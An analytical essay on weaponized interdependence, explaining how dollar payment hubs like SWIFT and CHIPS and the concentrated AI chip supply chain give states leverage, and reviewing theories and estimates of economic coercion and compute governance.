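# Weaponized interdependence and what financial chokepoints teach about AI compute governance

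## How international payments and AI chips reach their users

Weaponized interdependence means using authority over a central point in a global network to watch or pressure those who depend on it. The political scientists Farrell and Newman set out the theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), drawing mostly on the history of financial messaging and the internet. The same ideas now appear in debates about the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, because a few firms in a few countries make them.

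A government that can stop a bank's dollar payments or a laboratory's chip deliveries can make demands of the bank or the laboratory. But each time it uses that power, it gives them and other potential targets a reason to do without the dollar or the chip. Both effects are visible in Operation Economic Outcast, the campaign of financial pressure on Iran that the United States launched in August 2026. According to *Economic war on Iran will test the limits of US financial power* (2026), an article from OMFIF, a think tank for central banks, sanctions may raise demand for dollars in the short run, because institutions want to stay inside the US system, but may strengthen the case for gold and other payment channels over time. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on how payments and chips reach their users.

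### One dollar payment

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another in the same country, the central bank usually settles the payment by lowering one bank's balance and raising the other's. Few central banks open their systems to banks with no presence in the country, as Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada explain in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (2023). So a foreign bank opens a local-currency account at a bank that has access, which acts as its go-between, or correspondent.

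In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Matvos and Neiman's *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (2026), a Belarusian fertiliser producer sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and invoices in US dollars. Neither firm is American, but the customer's bank in Azerbaijan keeps its dollars at JPMorgan Chase, and the producer's bank in Belarus keeps its dollars at Citibank.

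The customer tells its bank to pay, and the bank sends an instruction to JPMorgan, most likely over SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that links more than 11,000 institutions. The message identifies the payer, the recipient, their banks and the amount in a standard format that the receiving bank's computers can read, but it does not transfer the money.

JPMorgan then debits the Azerbaijani bank's dollar account. The Azerbaijani bank calls this account its *nostro*, Italian for "ours", and JPMorgan, as the correspondent, calls it a *vostro*, "yours". If the Belarusian bank also had an account at JPMorgan, JPMorgan could complete the payment on its own ledger. The Bank of England's *Cross-border payments* illustrates this simple case. Here the Belarusian bank has no account at JPMorgan, so JPMorgan now owes Citi the money.

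Clearing is how banks sort out such debts, and large dollar payments clear mainly through two American systems. Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, moves the full amount of each payment from one bank's account at the Fed to the other's. CHIPS, a private network, matches payments that offset each other. If JPMorgan owes Citi $100 million and Citi owes JPMorgan $90 million, $10 million of funding can settle both. According to The Clearing House, which operates the network, a dollar of funding supported about $26 of payments on average in 2025 (*CHIPS*). Its *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) shows an average of $2.2 trillion a day in payments among 42 participants in the first four months of 2026. Other banks reach CHIPS through one of these participants.

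Settlement clears the debt when JPMorgan's balance at the Fed falls and Citi's rises. Citi then credits the Belarusian bank's dollar account, and the Belarusian bank pays the fertiliser producer. The sale has nothing to do with the United States, yet the decisive entries are all in ledgers at JPMorgan, the Fed and Citi. Dollar payments normally settle this way, though they can settle elsewhere. Hong Kong, for example, has its own dollar system, as Cipriani and colleagues note.

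The payment therefore passed through two hubs that carry so much traffic that others can hardly avoid them, and the two come under different laws. SWIFT carries payment messages but doesn't hold or settle funds. It is governed by Belgian law, so it has to follow EU regulations, and it says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks listed under EU regulations, and in 2022 and 2025 it did the same to listed Russian banks. The G-10 central banks oversee it jointly, led by the National Bank of Belgium. Dollar clearing happens at banks under US jurisdiction, which the US government can give orders to without EU approval.

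A bank can lose access to one hub and keep the other. The European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023) addresses whether a Russian bank would breach the EU's ban on messaging for certain Russian banks by using other means of communication, and replies that the ban applies directly to the messaging providers. A bank without SWIFT can still get its instructions through if it has a willing correspondent, though with more labour and more mistakes. For dollar payments, a bank with SWIFT but no dollar correspondent is worse off, because it can send instructions but has no account to be debited.

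The legal separation is incomplete. In November 2018, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks based on its own assessment. It called the step regrettable but said it was in the interest of the wider financial system.

### Why a foreign bank obeys

Primary sanctions bind people and firms within the sanctioning state's jurisdiction. US primary sanctions can still stop many payments between foreigners, because dollar payments can pass through US banks. If the US Treasury puts the Belarusian bank on its blocking list, Citi and JPMorgan must block the fertiliser payment, even though the buyer and seller are both foreign. To block a payment, a US bank takes in the money and freezes it so that the owner cannot get at it.

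Secondary sanctions penalize dealings that may have no connection to the United States. Suppose a bank in Dubai handles a payment in dirhams for an Iranian company, as local law allows. The United States has no general power to forbid that payment, but it can forbid US banks to keep an account for the Dubai bank. Many of the sanctions that the United States reimposed over Iran in 2018 were of this type, and Farrell and Newman point out that they applied to foreign firms that might have no American presence. According to OMFIF, the EU has long held that applying US sanctions on Iran outside US territory violates international law.

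In August 2026, the US Treasury's *Iran’s Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* announced a proposal against the five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank. The Treasury believed the branches had processed about $1.8 billion for companies with possible links to Iranian shadow banking. The proposal is an anti-money-laundering measure under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, not a secondary sanction, but like a secondary sanction it threatens a foreign bank's correspondent account. The draft rule from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, would forbid US banks to hold such an account for the branches. To keep the branches from getting around the ban through another foreign bank's US account, it would also require US banks to take reasonable steps to reject payments that involve the branches and arrive that way, and to check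 other foreign banks' accounts for them.

The UAE's central bank and Banque Misr both reacted well before any final rule. Within days, the central bank had opened an investigation into the branches, according to Semafor's *UAE investigates Egyptian bank targeted by US sanctions* (2026). By mid-September, Banque Misr had enlisted financiers, diplomats and Gulf allies to try to stop the measure, according to Africa Intelligence's *Banque Misr races to avert US blacklisting over Iran-linked transactions* (2026). Past cases help explain the hurry. *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, notes that many of the institutions FinCEN had earlier targeted with this power closed before the measures against them became final.

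Iranian business may bring in some fees, but the bank fears losing its dollar account, which serves every importer and exporter on its books. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, 90% of the banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents have one for dollars. Some foreign banks clear dollars through their own New York branches, so they also have a licence there to protect. The British Academy paper *Coercion and Currency* counts the reach of that licence among the ways the United States has weaponised the dollar.

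The American correspondent bank makes a similar calculation. Compliance checks are expensive, and the authorities may hold the correspondent liable for a client bank's violations of money-laundering law. Cipriani and colleagues report that high costs and low profits had already led banks to cut correspondent relationships over the preceding decade, especially with small or risky countries. The correspondent may therefore not have been keen to keep the relationship even before a threat from Washington.

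### One AI chip

An AI chip takes months to make, and the work is spread over several countries. The work starts with design software, which engineers use to lay out and test billions of transistors before the chip is made. The main suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a compilation of market shares along the supply chain, puts the top three firms at 74% of the market.

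The leading designer is Nvidia, also American. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, at more than 90%. Akimitsu more recently put the leading firm's share of the market for all AI accelerators at about 86%.

Nvidia designs the chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them, building up the circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then turn the pattern into circuitry. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with it. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92%, but the figure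 seems to come from a 2021 source, so it is only a rough guide to the current share.

Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside it, to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms make all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix is the largest, with a share of about 57%. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one component, and TSMC does roughly 90% of that too.

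The finished chips go into servers in data centres, some of which hold tens of thousands of chips. A few very large companies buy chips for their own use, but most AI developers rent them, chiefly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These three American firms together hold 63% of the cloud market, though that figure covers all cloud services and is only a proxy for their share of rented AI chips. Under this arrangement, called remote access, the customer sends instructions over a network to chips in a data centre elsewhere and gets results back. The owner keeps the hardware and can shut the customer out by closing the account or switching off the chips. A laboratory can use thousands of advanced chips in this way without importing any.

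### Export controls and compute governance

Governments usually restrict the supply of physical goods through export controls. A government lists sensitive items, and exporters need a licence to ship them to certain countries or buyers. The US Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that firms may not supply with specified goods without a licence.

These rules alone would not cover a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China. The foreign direct product rule is meant to cover such shipments. Under that rule, the United States claims control over some foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology, such as design software or factory equipment. If the product and the buyer or destination meet the rule's terms, the Taiwanese manufacturer needs an American licence.

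Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling, monitoring or allocating compute, the processing power that AI systems need. Export controls are one way to do this. A government can also require reports on very large training runs, or pay for universities to have access to chips. Sastry and colleagues sort the possible aims into visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (influencing who gets to build it) and enforcement (acting against those who break the rules).

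Their case for governing compute rests partly on its importance. The amount used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, and using more had reliably produced more capable systems. The other part is practical. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and talent is hard to measure. They argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern.

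- **Concentrated supply.** A few firms dominate several steps of production, and newcomers cannot quickly add capacity.
- **Excludability.** Whoever possesses a chip can keep others off it, and while one user occupies its processing power nobody else can have the same power.
- **Quantifiability.** Chips are countable, and their speed, memory and communication bandwidth are measurable, so a regulator can write a threshold in numbers.
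- **Detectability.** Large clusters are hard to hide. One that Amazon announced, with 20,000 Nvidia chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate no other input high on any. The ratings are their own judgement, and they add caveats about the last property in particular. An operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Even a visible data centre reveals little about the work done there, since most data centres also run non-AI computing. To learn which customers are training AI models, a government would need the owner to monitor and report on them, which would reduce their privacy.

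## What makes interdependence usable as a weapon

Many industries have a few dominant suppliers, but most of them give no government much power over foreigners. Farrell and Newman try to explain which industries do. They argue that businesses looking for efficiency build global networks, and that traffic comes to run through a few hubs, mostly in a handful of rich countries. A state with legal or physical authority over a hub can exploit it only if it has the laws and agencies to do so.

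### How hubs form

A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them, such as the accounts that banks hold with one another. In most large social networks, some nodes have far more ties than others.

One reason ties concentrate on a few nodes is preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to link to nodes that already have many ties. In the best-known model, which the physicists Barabási and Albert published in 1999, a newcomer's chance of linking to a node is proportional to the number of ties that node already has. A bank with 20 correspondents would then gain new ones four times as fast as a bank with 5, and the gap would keep widening. Network effects also concentrate ties, because a service becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Well-connected nodes also receive more information, so others link to them to share in it.

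SWIFT's early history is mostly a story of network effects. In the early 1970s, banks sent payment instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own messaging system and hoped to profit from other banks' use of it. Its rivals in Europe and the United States didn't want to depend on a competitor, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. They put it near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, when it carried its first message. Banks came to depend on SWIFT, which by 2016 served more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

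Regulators helped entrench SWIFT. It had refused to admit La Poste, the French post office, because it wasn't a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly in international payment messages and made it broaden access. More institutions joined, which made leaving less attractive for existing members. Even with a better product, a challenger to an established hub has to get many users to move at about the same time, since a bank that moves alone will find few others to exchange messages with.

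In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the introduction to a volume of responses he edited with Farrell and Newman, Drezner (2020) suggests that almost nobody foresaw this danger when governments let their banks become exposed to it. The United States was central to world finance long before it made much use of financial sanctions, and some Treasury officials resisted the first steps because they thought sanctions would backfire. Private ownership was also reassuring, since a small state has less reason to be wary of a cooperative of banks than of a pipeline that belongs to a foreign government. Some of the people who built these networks hoped to escape politics, according to *Weaponized Plumbing*, the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of Farrell and Newman's later book *Underground Empire*.

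### Authority over the hub and the means to use it

Most of the hubs grew up in the United States and other Western countries because those countries led the relevant technologies during the latest wave of globalisation. Farrell and Newman therefore expect only the United States, the European Union and increasingly China to gain much from weaponized interdependence, though other states may be able to cause disruption.

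Even these powers need jurisdiction over the hub. Where several jurisdictions share the important hubs, their governments may have to act together. A state also needs domestic laws that let officials give orders to the hub, and an agency with the expertise to do it. The US has such an agency in the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions. A government can't easily create one in a crisis, partly because its own citizens may fear that it will use the new authority against them.

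Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose book *Power and Interdependence* shaped how political scientists think about globalisation, accepted that the United States looked like a hub at first sight, but thought the world had several possible hubs. They expected dependence to become more even as less connected countries formed ties with one another. Farrell and Newman expect large hubs to attract still more traffic, at least in the short to medium term, and SWIFT's growth fits that. They also accept that users will leave once the drawbacks of staying outweigh the benefits, so the two pairs disagree partly about how long a lopsided network lasts.

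Power over a hub differs from the power of a large market. China has often made foreign companies form joint ventures with local firms in return for access to its customers. A company that refuses loses those customers but can still sell to everyone else. In a 2020 interview in The Wilson Quarterly, *Panopticons and Chokepoints*, Newman points out that China and Japan have big markets but in many areas lack the leverage over global networks that the United States has.

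Weaponized interdependence also differs from two-party dependence, where one country relies on another for a good it can't readily replace. Russia has used its gas pipelines against its neighbours since the 1990s, with what Drezner calls uneven results. He argues that this kind of dependence is easier to escape because a customer can look for another supplier. By contrast, a bank that wants to leave the dollar system needs the banks it deals with to leave too. Farrell made a similar point to the Japan Economic Foundation, saying that it would be highly inconvenient, but possible, for Japan to get the resources it buys from China elsewhere.

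### Watching and excluding

A state that controls a hub can learn what others are doing from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could observe everyone else. Britain had this advantage before the First World War. It was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, so its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how they might interrupt the flow.

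SWIFT's records offer a similar view of payments, and governments noticed this well before 2001. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access. SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should go to the banks. It resisted such pressure for most of the decade.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could lawfully subpoena SWIFT's data. SWIFT was based in Belgium but kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, which made the demand especially hard to resist. Under what became the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, the Treasury searched SWIFT messages for financial links between suspects, their associates and their funders. The programme was secret until *The New York Times* reported on it in June 2006. The case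 met both of Farrell and Newman's conditions, because the records were on American soil and the Treasury had the legal power to demand them.

European politicians objected to the programme on civil-liberties grounds, and Washington had Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner defend it. Farrell and Newman argue that the objections faded because the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the surveillance as long as the United States shared what it found. In 2017, after a joint review, the European Commission called the programme an important and efficient tool against terrorism. Because EU member states receive the intelligence, the Commission's assessment is better evidence of European acceptance than of the programme's effectiveness.

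The chokepoint effect is the controlling state's ability to cut others off from a hub or penalise their use of it. The United States and the EU used this ability in 2012 when they had SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Information from a hub can help a government decide whom to exclude, but exclusion also reduces the information the government can collect, because a disconnected bank no longer sends SWIFT messages.

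### Where the theory predicts limits

Control of hubs is not enough to let a state cut others off. The United States has not been able to shut countries out of the internet as readily as out of dollar payments, even though about 97% of internet traffic between continents runs through roughly 300 cables and a handful of American companies handle a huge share of the world's data. American intelligence agencies did use this concentration for surveillance, which Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, called "a home game for us". The PRISM programme, which the former contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, let the government compel technology companies to hand over foreigners' records. The government also had telecoms companies such as AT&T copy traffic in bulk from the internet's main lines.

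Farrell and Newman conclude that the United States could use the internet to watch people without its allies' consent, but not to cut anyone off. Since the 1990s, American policy had left internet companies largely to regulate themselves, and officials had few legal means of making them exclude anyone. Successive administrations also thought an open internet was good for democracy and American business. The United States even wrote exceptions into its sanctions on Iran so that technology companies could help keep communication there open.

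The case is a weaker test than it looks, because Washington mostly didn't want to exclude anyone. When it did, it sometimes succeeded. Stuster (2021), reviewing the volume for Lawfare in *The New Network Literature*, recounts Natasha Tusikov's example of WikiLeaks. Under US pressure, payment firms stopped handling its donations, it lost its web domain, and Amazon shut off its cloud storage. Officials did this without the kind of legal powers the Treasury uses on banks, though their target was one organisation and not a country. Juan Ortiz Freuler goes further, arguing in a paper summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *The weaponization of private corporate infrastructure* (2022) that the US government's use of corporate internet infrastructure as a weapon marks a new era and is helping to fragment the internet. Farrell and Newman acknowledged that domestic institutions can change when a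 country feels threatened, so the limit they found may have been temporary.

The EU has the opposite problem. It has jurisdiction over SWIFT, but in finance it had no equivalent of the Office of Foreign Assets Control, and its member states had to agree unanimously on sanctions. It banned messaging for Iranian banks in March 2012, a month after a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government sanction SWIFT itself. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted without American pressure. In data privacy, where it has strong regulators, the EU has been able to impose its rules on foreigners. Newman makes the same argument about its financial markets. Europe's bargaining power grew when authority over those markets moved from national capitals to the EU, even though the markets themselves didn't grow.

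Farrell and Newman had expected the United States and Europe to be able to weaponise SWIFT "so long as they agree", but in 2018 SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks even though the two disagreed over Iran. Farrell and Newman attribute the suspension to the threat of American sanctions. If they are right, the United States got its way at a hub in Europe without European consent. It may have been able to do so because the banks that own SWIFT need dollars.

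The theory predicts that no state should have much of this power over oil, because oil has many sellers and a liquid market with no single point of control. Emily Meierding's chapter in the volume supports this. In Stuster's summary, she finds that the United States would struggle to weaponise the energy market even with allies. Its power over oil exporters comes from outside that market, notably from its position in the system buyers use to pay for oil.

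But oil also has to be shipped, and about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran closed the strait in the opening days of its war with the United States and Israel in early 2026. According to Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), Iran hit a few ships with fairly cheap drones and missiles. Shipping companies then kept other Gulf states' oil out of the strait, while tankers carrying Iranian oil sailed freely. Prices soared, and by March Washington had eased sanctions on Russian oil and on some 140 million barrels of Iranian oil. Farrell and Newman were right that the oil market has no hub like SWIFT, but Iran could still choke off supply, and it needed no legal authority over the shipping companies to do so.

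### Fishman's three tests

Fishman, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, offers a more practical test for a true chokepoint, with three requirements. One country or a group of close allies must have a near-monopoly, the target must have no short-term substitute, and the controlling state must be able to hurt the target badly while suffering little itself. His examples show how a country can seem to have a chokepoint but fail one requirement.

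The United States lacks the market share to make its tariffs a chokepoint. It is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13% of global imports, so even a country that lost the whole American market could still sell to the other 87%. Brazil and China both sold much less to the United States in 2025 and still set records for total exports. For comparison, Fishman cites Nvidia's dominance in AI chips, China's refining of about 90% of the world's rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), and the dollar's part in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions. Each of those transactions involves two currencies, so currency shares add up to 200% and the dollar figure isn't quite comparable to the others.

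Medical masks make a poor weapon because the target can soon replace the supply. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when China kept its supplies at home, American shelves emptied. But masks are simple to make, and American factories quadrupled their N95 output within a year. Supplies were plentiful by the summer. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to start producing.

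Canada is exposed to American pressure because it sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and can't move its pipelines, but Americans also need those exports. One economist estimated that a 25% tariff on Canada would cost about $700 per American household. The Trump administration exempted the vast majority of Canadian goods from its 25% tariff, and by December 2025 the effective rate was 3.1%. The dependence is much more one-sided in rare earths, which the United States needs far more than China needs the sales. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, while US Geological Survey researchers estimate that losing 30% of the supply of neodymium, a single rare earth, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. The second figure comes from a model, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but even a large error would leave a wide gap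 between the two sums.

These tests are broader than Farrell and Newman's theory in that a country can pass them without controlling a network. China's hold on rare earths comes from its refineries, and a buyer gains nothing when other buyers use the same ones. The tests are also narrower, because Fishman's definition includes the harm to the controlling state, which Farrell and Newman say little about. Rare earths also suggest that two-party dependence can last longer than Drezner's argument implies. He wrote that China had weakened its long-run position by withholding them from Japan in 2010, yet on Fishman's figures China still had a near-monopoly sixteen years later.

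### Criticisms and replies

As the theory became popular, people quickly began to call every kind of economic pressure weaponized interdependence. Drezner warns that analysts use the label to attract attention and inflate threats. Farrell and Newman share the worry in *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, their closing chapter in the volume, and narrow the term in a way that excludes tariffs. They write that traditional sanctions deny a target access to the sanctioning country's own market, whereas the newer kind denies it access to the networks beneath the world economy.

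A state can apparently weaponise even a fairly balanced network if it is willing to pay for it. Florian Bodamer and Kaija Schilde studied the F-35 fighter programme, in which several countries make parts and no partner dominates as completely as the United States does in dollar clearing. The United States could still throw Turkey out, but replacing the Turkish parts would probably cost at least $1.5 billion.

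A more serious criticism, from Bruce Jentleson, is that Farrell and Newman measure the power a state has and pay too little attention to whether it gets what it wants. Drezner similarly argues that controlling a hub mainly makes a state more likely to try coercion, because it needs fewer allies and has less to fear from a rival that might rescue the target. But the target is still more likely to give in if, for instance, the demands are clear and the two sides don't expect to be in conflict for years to come. Drezner notes that the first Trump administration's financial sanctions brought no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although its secondary sanctions did work against European allies.

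A defender can reply that the theory explains who can inflict harm, and that whether a government yields depends on much else. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the 2019 article's, which is that states can use networks to "compel policy change". Thomas Oatley's chapter suggests a middle position, in which financial pressure worked against terrorist organisations and helped bring Iran to negotiate over its nuclear programme but has been less effective against a stronger power like Russia.

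Other critics think the theory assumes that companies obey governments too readily. A government uses a hub through the firm that runs it, and that firm may have its own interests and enough influence to protect them. SWIFT, for example, resisted in the 1990s, but it gave way once the Treasury had a legal order and a strong enough reason to use it. Intelligence agencies sometimes acted without a company's knowledge, as when they tapped the flows between Google's data centres. So companies can probably delay or limit a government's use of a hub more often than they can prevent it.

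One of Stuster's two complaints is that Farrell and Newman caricature the liberal theorists, who never imagined that interdependence would end conflict. Keohane defined cooperation as a process in which states use their discord to adjust to one another. The complaint is fair as a point about tone, but SWIFT's history still counts against the liberals' specific prediction that dependence would even out.

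Stuster also disagrees with Harold James about what weakens a hub's power. James argues in the volume that dominant powers now undermine themselves through overuse, because each use drives others to build alternatives. Stuster replies that a rising power like China would want its own networks in any case, and that the mere possibility of being watched or cut off should be enough to make others prepare. Some evidence supports James, since the Europeans set up a separate channel for trade with Iran only after the United States had reimposed its sanctions. But European governments are also paying for "sovereign clouds" beyond Washington's reach, even though Fishman lists cloud services among the areas that Washington has not yet exploited. Fishman thinks the Europeans are reacting to what Washington has done elsewhere. If so, overuse of one American hub can drive customers away from another.

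## How the power of exclusion depends on substitutes

James and Stuster disagree about what prompts other countries to build alternatives to a hub, but both think alternatives weaken it. The size of the effect depends on how easily users can switch, which Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) try to measure in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. They model a world in which one state controls a service that everyone else finds useful, then estimate how much power the United States and China have over other economies.

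### Inside and outside the network

Suppose a bank makes a profit of $100 million a year with access to American financial services and would make $60 million without it. The bank will comply with any demand that costs it up to $40 million and refuse one that costs more. Clayton and colleagues define power as the gap between these two profits. In symbols, the bank complies if V − T ≥ V°, where V is its profit inside the network, T is the cost of the demand and V° is its profit outside. The demand might be to pay money, drop a customer or stop using a rival's service.

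Good substitutes raise V° and so shrink the gap. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, give the example of ASML's lithography machines. A threat to withhold them from China has force only to the extent that China can't buy or make a close substitute.

The model has three stages. First, every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms, and it can't change these policies later. It might, for instance, subsidise a domestic payment system or limit its banks' use of the American one. Second, the controlling state makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a bank that refuses its demand loses access. Finally, the banks do business using whatever services they still have.

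The order matters because a country can't build a financial system in the weeks after losing access to one. A government has to choose its defences before it hears the demand, so it acts on what it expects the controlling state to do. The model is therefore closer to Stuster than to James, since a country may want an alternative even if nobody has been cut off yet. Past use of a hub would still matter if it changed what governments expected.

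The model also assumes that the controlling state loses nothing by carrying out a threat, because each bank is so small that its exclusion affects nobody else. That may be roughly right for the UAE branches of one Egyptian bank, but it is wrong for a large economy. The assumption also means that Fishman's requirement that the controlling state suffer little itself is always met in the model.

### What exclusion costs a buyer

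The cost to a buyer of losing a hub depends mainly on *w*, the share of its spending that goes to the hub's input, and *e*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the buyer switches between suppliers. If *e* is 5 and one supplier's price rises 1% relative to the others, the buyer cuts its purchases from that supplier by about 5% relative to the rest.

Economists often assume that *e* stays constant, which makes the cost easy to work out. Give each supplier a score that rises with its quality and falls with its price, and let B be the sum of the scores. A supplier's share of the buyer's spending is its score divided by B, and the buyer's cost per unit of output is proportional to B^(−1/(e − 1)). This requires *e* to be above 1, since otherwise the buyer couldn't do without any of its suppliers. Exclusion removes the hub's score from the sum, which falls from B to (1 − w)B.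 Dividing the new unit cost by the old one gives the factor by which exclusion multiplies the buyer's costs:

(1 − w)^(−1/(e − 1))

| Hub's share of spending | Cost factor if e = 5 | Cost factor if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.11 | 20 |
| 85% | 1.61 | 6.67 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 2.22 |

With *e* at 5, the unit cost of a buyer that spends 95% on the hub more than doubles when it loses access. If the buyer had already moved ten points of its spending elsewhere, the increase would be 61%. Moving another thirty points would bring it down to 22%. The first ten points lower the unit cost after losing access by the same proportion as the next thirty, because each step triples the share spent outside the hub, from 5% to 15% and then to 45%.

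A supplier's share of a buyer's spending reflects how good the alternatives are. If a buyer that is free to choose spends only 5% of its total with all other suppliers combined, those suppliers are probably worse or more expensive, and the buyer would have to rely on them if the main supplier excluded it.

Exclusion hurts far more when the elasticity *e* is 2. At a share of 95%, the buyer's unit cost then rises twentyfold. The elasticity is likely to be low at first, since a bank that loses its correspondent today will have the same contracts, software and staff tomorrow. It rises as the bank finds other services and learns to use them. So even if a hub's share stays the same, the state that controls it has more power over the next month than over the next five years, and the share may also fall in that time. Clayton and colleagues' estimates are meant for a medium run in which firms can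 rearrange all their purchases but countries can't build new financial systems, so they probably understate the first shock.

The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers will serve the excluded buyer at their old prices. That is reasonable for one small buyer. If those suppliers are short of capacity, or if many buyers lose access to the hub at once, prices will rise and exclusion will cost more than the table shows.

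### From one buyer to a whole economy

The same expression appears in the statistic Clayton and colleagues use to measure power, but there the share covers only foreign purchases. The United States can stop a Turkish firm from using American banks, but the firm can still use Turkish ones. The statistic therefore also accounts for domestic substitutes, as well as how much the economy spends on the input and how strongly profits respond to costs.

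In their figures for 2019, the United States and its allies supply 78% of the financial services that the average country buys from abroad. The calculations use a low elasticity for finance, 1.78, compared with 6 for all other goods and services. Losing those suppliers would then make the bundle of foreign financial services about seven times as expensive.

But the average country buys only 17% of its financial services abroad. Once its firms have shifted towards domestic providers, the overall cost of financial services is up by about 43%. Finance makes up about 5% of spending on inputs, so total costs rise by about 1.8%. Under the paper's assumption about returns to scale, profits fall by roughly four times that, or 7%. If profits are a fifth of national income, as one version of the model implies, the country loses about 1.4% of its income.

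A sevenfold price increase translates into a fairly mild recession in these estimates. One reason to doubt this result is that "financial services" here covers insurance and asset management as well as payments. A domestic bank may be able to replace a foreign insurer but not a correspondent bank that handles dollar payments. Clayton and colleagues suspect that pooling these services hides how concentrated international payments are, which would make their estimates of financial power too low.

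### American finance and Chinese goods

The United States alone supplies 22% of the average country's foreign financial services. Together with its allies, including the euro area, Britain, Japan, Canada and Switzerland, it supplies 78%, and the share exceeds 80% or 90% for many countries. China supplies 5%. For other goods and services, the average shares are 54% for the United States and its allies and 12% for China.

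Adding the allies multiplies the American share of finance by three and a half, but on these averages it multiplies the resulting power by about six and a half. Washington therefore has reason to care about its allies' cooperation even where its own banks are large.

The estimates for individual countries measure lost profit in log points, which are close to percentages when small. The United States alone has power of 13.8 over Mexico, of which 3.8 comes from finance. China's power over Vietnam is 6.8, of which less than 0.1 comes from finance. The coalition's power over the UAE is 37.2, the highest in its table, and 26.6 of that comes from finance. Singapore, a financial centre with close ties to China, is the main country over which finance gives China much power.

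Clayton and colleagues summarise American power as relying on financial services and Chinese power as relying on manufacturing. The claim about China is well supported, but their country tables support only a weaker claim about the United States. When the United States acts alone, finance supplies most of its power over only 4 of the 36 economies listed. For the coalition, finance supplies most of the power over only one of 25, the UAE. An earlier version of the paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), called finance "the key source" of American power, while the 2026 version calls it "an important source".

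Finance gives the coalition a lot of power for its size. In a simplified form of the statistic, a dollar that the average country spends on the coalition's financial services gives the coalition about 13 times as much power as a dollar spent on its other exports. This is partly because the coalition has a high share of finance and partly because the elasticity is low. The elasticity is uncertain, however, and Clayton and colleagues find that American financial power would shrink quickly if the elasticity were 3 or more.

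Broad categories probably hide Chinese power as well. The estimate of China's power over the United States is about 1, which is hard to reconcile with Fishman's figures on rare earths. The main estimates lump rare earths together with everything else China exports, and even the more detailed version, with 45 industries, is too coarse to isolate them or particular parts of the semiconductor supply chain. Finer trade data exist, but they are noisier, and there are few good estimates of how easily buyers can switch.

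### How much a small alternative is worth

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article for the IMF's magazine, that even a small alternative network can greatly weaken a dominant state's leverage. They write that a country that depends on the controlling state for 95% of an input must accept whatever terms it demands, but that at 85% the leverage "dissipates rapidly". American officials often take comfort in the small size of China's financial network, but on this argument its market share understates how much it weakens American power.

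Their own statistic shows a smaller effect in the same direction. In its simplest form, power falls by 37% when the controlling state's share drops from 95% to 85%. If a rival network grew from 1% of the market to 10%, the controlling state's power would halve, and it would lose less power if the rival gained another ten points. But a 10% alternative doesn't make a country safe, because the controlling state would still have half its original power.

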